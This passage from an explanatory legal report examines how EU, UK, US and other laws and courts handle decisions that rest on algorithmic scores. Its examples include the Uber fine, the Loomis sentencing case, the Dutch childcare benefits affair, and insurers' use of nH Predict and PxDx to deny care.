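On 17 August 2026 the same Dutch regulator fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaching Article 22 by deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, explains that Uber suspended accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when customers gave a driver low ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all. The effect on drivers was significant because they cannot earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked.

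Uber disputes the findings and says it will appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also considers the fine disproportionate, because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The regulator calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

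Because the regulator found no human involvement, its decision gives little guidance on how much would have been enough. But if Uber persuades a court on appeal that employees reviewed the permanent deactivations, the court may have to examine how they did it.

The AP recently looked at a sample of debt collection agencies, some of which use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt. It thinks there is a real possibility that agencies make prohibited automated decisions without knowing it, according to a report by the Dutch news agency ANP, *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*. Managers can easily believe that their staff make the decisions when the staff only pass on what the software recommends.

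### Laws that reach decisions people sign

Two newer EU laws do not require a decision to be based "solely" on automated processing. One is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Its Article 86 covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person carefully considered and signed the decision. The affected person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

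This applies well to the loan officer who deferred to the system. "The light was red" accurately describes the system's role, and the bank would have to give that description together with the main elements of the decision.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, their eligibility for essential public benefits, and risk and pricing in life and health insurance. But Article 86 applies only if the person considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where no other EU law already gives her the same right. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so a table of care hours like the one in Arkansas might fall outside it.

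Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on their output, which the article calls automation bias. This is a modest remedy, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator did so even though they had been told beforehand which other indicators to check.

The Austrian social affairs ministry's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to explanation. EU legislators then adopted amendments to the AI Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review reported in July that the amendments postpone the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date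 applies to credit and benefits.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, so its original date may still hold. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

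The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive will give borrowers a firmer right to an explanation from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. If a lender's assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, she can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal.

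"Involves" is a much easier test to meet than "solely". It covers the yellow case that goes to an analyst and the officer who averaged his estimate with the model's. The lender must describe how the processing affected the decision, so it would have to tell that officer's customer that the score had changed the outcome.

A directive takes effect through national laws, so some of this depends on how each country words its version. The Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, published an opinion on a draft financial rule that appears to implement the directive. According to the opinion, the draft grants the same rights as Articles 22 and 15(1)(h) of the GDPR in slightly different words. If Dutch courts agreed, they might limit the rule to decisions based solely on automated processing, even though its text omits "solely", and a customer whose refusal was signed by a human would gain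 nothing.

### Britain's test of human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

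An officer who signs off on every red light would probably fail this test, and the statute makes that easier to argue than the word "solely" alone did. The test concerns what the person at the bank contributed, whereas the CJEU in SCHUFA looked at how strongly the bank relied on the score. The two approaches may give different results for an analyst who reads each file conscientiously but nearly always agrees with the credit bureau. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments into account but do not have to follow them.

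The Act is looser in other respects. British organisations no longer need a special justification for most solely automated decisions, although strict limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Instead, they must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The government can also issue regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a minister could change the definition without a new Act of Parliament.

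A customer gets none of these safeguards if an analyst took a meaningful part in the decision. Good practice may go further than the law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO and The Turing Issue Draft Guidance on Explaining Decisions* describes guidance that the British regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, drafted some years ago on explaining decisions made with AI assistance. Under the draft, organisations were to explain, among other things, what effect a decision may have on the person. A refused borrower can cite such guidance in a complaint but cannot enforce it.

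### Proposed changes to Article 22

The EU may loosen its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. Its version of Article 22 would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier for an online lender to refuse people automatically, though the lender would still owe them the safeguards. The Dutch government warned that parts of the package went beyond streamlining and threatened core principles of data protection, according to PPC Land.

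The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed on their own position, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, Article 22 still applies as the CJEU interpreted it.

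A less conspicuous change affects access requests, which people use to obtain an explanation under Article 15. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the member states would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if the organisation can show abusive intent. Its example is someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This should not affect a refused borrower who asks once, but campaigners who organise hundreds of similar requests to find out how a model treats different people might have to defend their motives.

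The table compares the laws as they stand, from the position of someone whom a bank or agency has refused because of a score.

| Law | No person took part in the denial | A person signed the denial |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Explanation on request | Explanation if the signature was a mere token. If a lender drew strongly on an outside score, the company that calculated it must explain the score. Otherwise doubtful |
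| AI Act, Article 86 (start date uncertain) | Explanation on request if the system is high-risk and no other EU law gives the same right | The same |
| Consumer Credit Directive, from 20 November 2026 | Explanation and review on request, for most consumer loans | The same, if the assessment involved automated processing |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | The same, but only if the person's involvement was not meaningful |

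## What have courts asked of public bodies that could not explain a score?

In addition to data protection law, a public body that uses a risk score must follow rules that don't bind a bank. These are administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers, and, in the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process. People who lost care, benefits or their liberty after an official consulted a score have relied on these rules in court, and several have won. But judges have mostly asked whether the agency explained its decision, and rarely whether the official exercised independent judgment.

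### The rules that apply to an official who defers

English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but a statute may impose one, and judges will require reasons where fairness calls for them. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that an agency must tell a welfare recipient why it intends to stop his payments, in enough detail for him to contest both the facts and how it applied the law.

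When a statute gives an official a choice, she must also make it herself. She may follow a policy, but if she applies it so rigidly that she never considers an exception, she "fetters" her discretion. A related rule, against unlawful delegation, bars her from handing the choice to someone the statute didn't authorise. Both rules came up in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English case about a company that wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The agriculture minister didn't, so the housing minister refused the request. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide.

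Kazim and Tomlinson, citing *Lavender*, suggest that an official who follows a score without reflection may be fettering her discretion. They add that she may have ignored something the law required her to consider, or failed in her duty to find out enough about the facts. If she uses a score for a decision it was not designed to support, she may have considered something irrelevant. When they wrote in 2023, courts had not applied these principles to automation bias.

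The fettering argument would not have worked in Arkansas because the nurses had no discretion to fetter. Their clients had to challenge the rules instead.

Proof is a bigger obstacle. If an official overlooked a doctor's letter, the claimant can point to the letter, and the court needn't ask whether a score distracted the official. It is much harder to show that a whole office defers to scores. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system that sorts cases by risk, and officials who then make an adverse decision in every high-risk case. A claimant would need detailed data on the office's decisions, which the government may not collect or publish. Even with that data, a high rate of agreement between the officials and the system would not prove deference.

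### A care budget in Kensington

Rafaela Savva was 70, had diabetes and heart disease, and rarely left her basement flat in London. Her local council gave her a weekly sum to buy care. She and her social worker filled in a questionnaire, which produced a points total. A "resource allocation system" then turned the points into an indicative budget by comparing her with other people in the area. A panel of managers set the final amount after considering that figure and the social worker's assessment.

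In December 2009 the system produced £112.21 a week and the panel awarded £170.45. This was the same sum the panel had awarded in July, although her points had risen since then. The council's letter stated the new budget and enclosed her assessment, but did not explain how the panel had reached the figure.

In *Savva v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a council may lawfully use a tool's figure as a starting point for a budget. The council's panel had not deferred to the tool and had set the budget about half above its figure, which helped the council defend its use of the tool. In the lower court, the council's lawyer had conceded that there would be at least a persuasive argument against the council if the tool had been the only basis for the budget.

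No statute required the council to give reasons, but the Court of Appeal held that fairness did, because someone who receives only a figure can't tell whether the council calculated it properly. The council objected that it had about 5,000 recipients. The judges accepted that the duty would be a real burden and still imposed it, but they thought a council might meet it by offering reasons on request.

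The Court of Appeal would have been satisfied with short reasons listing the services Savva needed, the time each would take and the assumed hourly cost. Her assessment already allowed 11 hours and 15 minutes of care a week, so £170.45 works out at about £15.15 an hour. If the council had stated that rate, she could have phoned a few care agencies to check whether it was realistic.

This explanation doesn't mention the points or the tool. The Court thought the council could explain the tool on its website rather than in every letter. But a panel that had simply adopted the tool's £112.21 could not honestly have written the list, because the tool had reached that figure by comparing Savva's points with other people's, not from hours and rates. The requirement therefore puts some indirect pressure on a panel to work out its own budget.

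The panel itself also had to give the reasons, in writing. The council had argued that Savva could ask her social worker later, but the Court said the social worker's answer would lack authority. The High Court had been similarly cautious about late explanations in the decision under appeal, *Savva v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010). On the first day of that hearing, the council's head of assessment filed a statement explaining that the July budget had been generous. The judge found no evidence that the panel had taken this into account in December. He quashed the decision and ordered the panel to reconsider and give reasons. It did so, and Savva did not challenge the new decision.

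The UK Supreme Court later approved the use of such tools as a guide. Legal Action Group's *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire CC* summarises the court's 2012 ruling in the case of a man with critical needs who thought his budget of £84,678 was too low.

### Access to the tool itself

Some claimants need to run the tool rather than read about it. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments are worth their cost, used a computer model to assess drugs made by the company Eisai and refused to give Eisai a fully working copy. With a working copy, a company can change one assumption and see whether the drug becomes good value. In 2008 the Court of Appeal held that the refusal was unfair. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) report that the court rejected NICE's arguments about confidentiality and cost. The ruling gave Eisai the chance to test the model but did not approve its drugs.

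In *Ames* (2018), the Legal Aid Agency, which pays defence lawyers in England, offered a fee for a defendant's barrister but would not disclose the "calculator" it had used. The High Court called this refusal "untenable" and held that it made the offer invalid.

In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court went further and ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for cheaper electricity. Source code is useful to an organisation with programmers, as a working model is to a drug company, but an individual like Savva would have learned more from the hourly rate assumed for her care.

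### What Idaho's assessors could explain

Idaho's disabled residents received a good deal of information about their budgets. Assessors hired by a state contractor visited each person, ticked boxes on a six-page inventory and typed the answers into the state's software. For a woman known as K.C., the software started from a fixed sum of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach her budget for the year. It then exported the spreadsheet and the assessor's answers into a notice.

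In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2012), the state asked the US District Court for the District of Idaho to approve this notice. Judge Lynn Winmill refused because the notice didn't explain why anyone's budget had changed. K.S., another recipient, had lost $8,668.41, a fifth of her budget. The state said she could find the reason by comparing her forms with the previous year's. The judge tried this and couldn't find it. As far as he could tell, her condition hadn't changed.

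The notice also contained a rule that if the new figure differed from last year's budget by more than 25 per cent, the software would use an upper or lower alternative instead. In the state's example, the formula gives someone $40,800. He gets $57,600 if his last budget was $62,000, $40,800 if it was $52,000, and $24,000 if it was $32,000. Three people with identical needs could each follow the arithmetic and still not know why their budgets should differ so much.

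The state argued that assessors could not explain the cuts because they did not need to know the dollar amounts in the software or any programme-wide changes the state had made to payments. Judge Winmill agreed that they could not explain those things. But Laurel Larsen, a former assessor, testified that an assessor always knows which answers have changed since last year and why. If a guardian reported that a man could now do his laundry with supervision, she could write that down. Listing all the changes would take her half an hour at most.

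The judge therefore divided the work of explaining. Assessors could describe what had changed in the person's life, and officials who knew about programme-wide changes had to describe those that affected him. Neither group would need to understand the whole tool. The state claimed that explanations would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and new software that might cost millions. The judge thought this estimate was greatly overstated.

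A higher court upheld the ruling in 2015. In the meantime, an injunction restored budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels and barred further cuts until the state sent proper notices. The injunction eventually covered a class of about 3,600 people.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Winmill of the US District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state had started with records for 3,512 people, but its software could use only 733 of them. One of the discarded records showed a budget of $24 million. The state estimated that the tool gave up to 15 per cent of people too little, but had never checked how many were actually affected. The state replied that the average person spent less than his budget allowed. The judge answered that hundreds of people could still be going without adequate care.

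For a time, people could also ask a human to reconsider the tool's figure. Reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, so they often used their power to disagree with the tool. That percentage isn't the tool's overall error rate, because people with strong grounds were presumably more likely to ask for a review. The state then abolished the reviews. People could still appeal, but the programme manager who first looked at the file could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it. A hearing officer could later send a case back but could not raise the budget.

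The ACLU of Idaho, which brought the case, says in *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* that the judge held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". He gave the state 90 days to propose fixes, and the parties settled. National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* lists some of the terms: recipients could copy the booklet containing their assessor's scores, notices would explain changes better, and the state would write down what someone must show to get a higher budget.

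The judge awarded the winning side $400,234.26 in legal fees for four years of litigation. He refused to deduct the hours the lawyers had spent investigating the budget tool, because their successful arguments depended on understanding it.

### What Arkansas had failed to announce

The seven people who sued in an Arkansas state court in January 2017 relied on a different duty, arguing that the department had not properly told the public it was about to replace the nurses' judgement with an algorithm. They said the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent.

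A judge stopped the department from cutting the seven claimants' hours while the case went on. The Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld this order in November 2017 and held that the claimants did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen decided the main question in their favour. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, he found that its public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the new method, and he barred it from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

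The ban protected some 8,000 people, none of whom had to show that the tool had got their own case wrong. But an agency can repair a failure to announce a rule by announcing it, and that doesn't explain to recipients why they are in their tier. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Judge Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned the order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp objected that the department had got round the ban by "running to the legislature", according to the same newspaper's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

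### Secret scores in Wisconsin and Houston

Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, and these rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned that rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The company that sold COMPAS treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret.

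In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court found no violation of due process. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers entered into the tool, many of which came from him or from public records. The Arkansas recipients could also check their answers, but that had not been enough in their case.

The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other grounds that support the sentence independently. Sentencing reports must also warn judges that the company keeps its weights secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

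Warnings probably don't do much, given how little a reminder helped the pilots in the simulator. The limit on the use of the score is also hard to apply. A judge may consider the score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence, but if he gives it any weight, it will make the difference in some cases, as it did for the loan officer who averaged his own estimate with the model's. The judge can then list independent grounds in good faith without noticing that the score changed the outcome. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself did not understand the tool well enough.

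Loomis's challenge did not change his sentence. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score, and in 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Houston's teachers did better in a federal court that same year. The school district used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test results, and it used the ratings when deciding whom to dismiss. Teachers could not reproduce their scores because the company kept its method secret. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew was wrong, because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores.

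In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He thought the company that produced the scores could keep its method secret, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

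The two rulings are hard to reconcile on what a person must be able to check. Loomis could check only his answers, while the Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to check the result. One explanation is that a low score alone could end a teacher's career, whereas the Wisconsin court believed the score was only one of many items in Loomis's file.

### Dutch officials who did not know why a file was on their desk

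From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Kazim and Tomlinson note that nationality was among the model's criteria. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the staff received no information about why an application had scored high.

An official in this position knows only that something may be wrong. She searches the file until she finds, say, a missing receipt, which she can then give as the reason for stopping the benefit. That reason may be true. But a neighbour with the same receipt missing keeps her benefit because no official opened her file, and the letter doesn't explain why the authority picked one parent over the other. If it did so partly because one of them was not Dutch, neither the parent nor the official will learn that.

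The consequences were severe because the authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who could not prove she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee also criticized the administrative courts. The government resigned the next month.

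The model was only one cause of the harm. Many of the families who suffered most came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined them even without a score. Compensation came mainly through political decisions, starting with a payment of €30,000 to each parent the state accepted as a victim. The data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

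In the same year, a court in The Hague stopped the government from using SyRI, a separate system that combined data from many agencies to flag possible benefit fraud. The state had disclosed too little about how the system worked for the judges to check it.

### Does a person have to have decided?

If an official contributes only a signature, a court could hold that she has made no decision. An Australian court accepted a version of this idea in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), and the taxpayer lost. He had received a computer-generated letter stating a sum that would settle his debt, apparently including interest, and had paid it. The tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that nobody had decided to waive the rest of the interest. Two of the three judges agreed, reasoning that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and that no official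 had gone through one.

Justice Kerr dissented. Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection*, quotes his observation that complex decisions without human mental processes are "rapidly becoming unexceptional". She argues that the majority's test leaves a gap between the legal meaning of a decision and the way agencies now work. Under that test, if nobody thought about a benefits claimant's case, the agency might say that it had made no decision for her to challenge.

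Canadian judges have tended to look at the result. Immigration officers in Canada use Chinook, a program that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that software had really made the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made it and ruled against him, holding that the decision had to be reasonable on the record, whether or not anyone had used artificial intelligence. This test is practical, but a plausible rationalisation may pass it as easily as the actual reason for the decision.

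The same court was more demanding in *Barre v. Canada* (2022). Two women from Somalia had lost their refugee status after officials matched their photographs with those of Kenyan students. The women suspected the officials had used facial recognition software, but a tribunal had let the government keep its method secret. The court sent the case back for a new hearing.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allows agencies to make some decisions by algorithm, but it barred them from basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. *Case 2* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), a comparison of national laws written with lawyers from other countries, quotes the Council's reason, which is that the agency must be able to explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it processed her case. An agency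 could not meet that condition with a model that retrained itself every night. It might still use a model that it had trained once and then frozen, if it could explain the results.

The courts' demands therefore differ a good deal, and so does what the claimants took home.

| Case | What the court required | What the claimant obtained |
|---|---|---|
| *Savva* | The panel's own reasons for the individual budget | A new decision with reasons |
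| *Eisai* | Disclosure of a working copy of the model | A chance to test the model |
| *K.W.* | Reasons for each change in a budget, and later a more reliable tool and a better appeal | Earlier budgets restored for the time being, then a settlement |
| *Ledgerwood* | Proper public notice of the new method | A ban on the tool until the state adopted it correctly |
| *Loomis* | Warnings, and grounds for the sentence apart from the score | Nothing |
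| *Houston* | A way to verify the score, if the claim succeeded at trial | A settlement that barred dismissals based on unverifiable scores |
| *Pintarich* | A human mental process before there is a decision | Nothing |
| *Haghshenas* | A reasonable decision, with or without software | Nothing |

The court in *Loomis* came closest to asking for an independent human judgement, but it did not examine how much the score had influenced the judge who used it.

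### Reasons that turn up in court

An agency that has refused someone because of a score may hire a good lawyer and find better reasons before the hearing. Zußner and Wang and their co-authors consider a hypothetical case in which a local authority refuses Ms Tramp a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. The authority relies on a negative opinion from an AI program, but tells her only that a licence would be against the public interest. It later offers the court reasons written by a human.

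According to the contributions on Austria, China, the Netherlands and the EU, the original explanation is inadequate, but national laws differ on whether reasons given later can make up for it. In China they can't, because an agency may not defend a decision with evidence that it collected afterwards. A Dutch court can overlook the defect if it finds that Ms Tramp suffered no disadvantage. Italian courts accept an explanatory note, but they may still annul the refusal if the note contains different reasons from those that led to it.

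Under German law, an authority may supply missing reasons later, but they must be the considerations that actually led to the refusal. The German contributors conclude that an authority that had left such a choice to a self-learning program, assuming the law allowed it, would have to find out why the program had rejected Ms Tramp. If it couldn't, the court would order a new decision and forbid the authority to use the program for that purpose. This is the strictest position in the comparison, but it is a prediction, because no German court has had such a case.

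In Austria, the administrative court would solve the problem more directly by examining Ms Tramp's application itself and giving its own reasons for granting or refusing the licence. She would then have a decision that a person had considered, but she might never learn why the program had turned her down.

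## What happened when health insurers' reviewers followed a prediction?

Reporters and patients' lawyers accuse naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, of rating its staff on how closely they keep to a model's predicted discharge dates. UnitedHealth denies that the model decided anyone's coverage, and no court has settled the matter. A nurse rated this way may press for a patient's discharge from a rehabilitation facility on the predicted day even if she thinks he needs another week. Unlike the students in the flight simulator, who were too trusting, she already disagrees with the prediction, so training her to be more sceptical would achieve little.

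### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the American public health insurance for older and some disabled people. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with the government, according to the health policy research organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). These plans cover post-acute care, which is nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. NaviHealth has managed this care for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019 and also works for other insurers.

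Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. It compares the patient with a database of about six million earlier patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. UnitedHealth Group's court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), lists several other outputs, including the patient's likely progress, the risk of returning to hospital and where similar patients went afterwards.

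A forecast of how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility does not measure how long he should stay. If many earlier patients went home on day 17 because their insurers stopped paying, a model trained on their stays will predict that the next patient will leave at about the same time. Medicare's test is whether he needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility.

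UnitedHealth describes the procedure as follows. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to plan the patient's discharge, for example by ordering safety equipment for his home. She also uses it to help set the date of his next review. On that date she collects his records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only a medical director, who is a doctor, can deny coverage. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

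### A target of one per cent

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a patient predicted to stay 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to a coordinator's average, she would have slightly more room. With 50 patients each predicted to stay 20 days, their stays could exceed the predictions by ten days in total. One patient who needed another month would use three times that allowance, and the coordinator would have to get others out early to compensate.

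Such a target also makes it hard to tell whether the model is right. If staff adjust stays to match the predictions, the predictions will look accurate whether or not the patients were ready to go home.

UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict only helps people plan. The company says that coordinators set review dates using their own clinical judgement, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

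In a 2024 inquiry, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined three large insurers, all of which insisted that people made the final denials. The subcommittee's later letter to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, said the inquiry had documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow a machine's recommendations (2026). The inquiry also found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. This doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

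The prediction could have affected denials even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same rate, but nH Predict predicts 15 days for one and 25 for the other. The first patient's coordinator reviews his case on day 15 and, with her target in mind, refers it to a medical director instead of approving more days. The director reads the records, thinks the case is borderline and denies further coverage. No doctor looks at the second patient's file until day 25. The director never saw the prediction and can truthfully give clinical reasons for the denial, but he reviewed the case on day 15 because of the prediction. The Dutch officials who examined high-scoring benefit claims were in a similar position.

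### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

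In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but he let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the court can examine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether anyone needed more care. The court will therefore have to ask who made the decisions, which judges have seldom done in cases against public bodies.

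The promise may have been narrow. A doctor who signs a denial under pressure, or without much thought, is still a physician, and UnitedHealth could argue that it promised nothing more. The plaintiffs also rely on an implied duty of good faith, which might help them if the doctors' part was a formality.

On 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order* (2026), required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. It does not have to disclose the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. The personnel records are probably more useful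 to the plaintiffs than the code would be, because they could show what happened to coordinators who approved more days of care than nH Predict had predicted.

The magistrate judge left open whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the company amend its answer and gave the families suing it until 14 October to disclose their experts. The amendment concerned the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The families had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier. The case is moving towards a decision on whether the families can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

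### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, another large insurer, used a much simpler system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna would pay for the treatment. If a doctor had ordered a vitamin D test for a patient whose diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system marked the claim for denial and one of Cigna's doctors signed off on the denial.

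In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx did not use artificial intelligence and that it checked the codes for common, low-cost procedures so that doctors got paid faster. It also said that nobody was denied care, since the patients had already been treated. Those patients could still be left with the bill. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October members asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

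Anyone at Cigna could have understood PxDx. The company could have told a patient, "We do not pay for this test for your diagnosis," and that would have been the actual reason for the denial. But a doctor's signature suggests that someone also considered whether this patient needed the test, perhaps because of symptoms that the patient's own doctor had noted but not coded. A list of codes doesn't contain enough information to decide that, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to do it. So even when everyone understands a model and the reason given for a denial is accurate, the person who signs it can have exercised no judgement.

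### What the patient had to be told

Under federal rules, a Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the patient's medical history and the doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A doctor or other suitably qualified professional must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay, but that they could not end coverage based on the prediction alone and had to reassess the patient first.

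If an insurer refuses a request for care, such as admission to a facility, its notice must state the specific reasons in understandable language. The rule is weaker for patients who are already in a skilled nursing facility, as Lokken was. They receive a "Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage" at least two days before their coverage ends. This notice must give the end date and explain how to appeal, but it need not give a reason. The insurer must send a detailed explanation, with the relevant facts about the patient and the coverage rule it applied, only if the patient appeals or asks for one. Many patients whose stays nH Predict helped schedule may therefore never have received a reason.

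Healthcare Dive reports that in 2015 CMS cited 45 per cent of the Medicare Advantage contracts it audited for incomplete denial letters.

Since January 2026 insurers have also had to give the doctor or facility a specific reason when they refuse to approve care in advance (prior authorisation). CMS had proposed a separate rule on AI in Medicare Advantage, mainly to prevent discrimination, but decided in April 2025 not to adopt it with that year's other changes.

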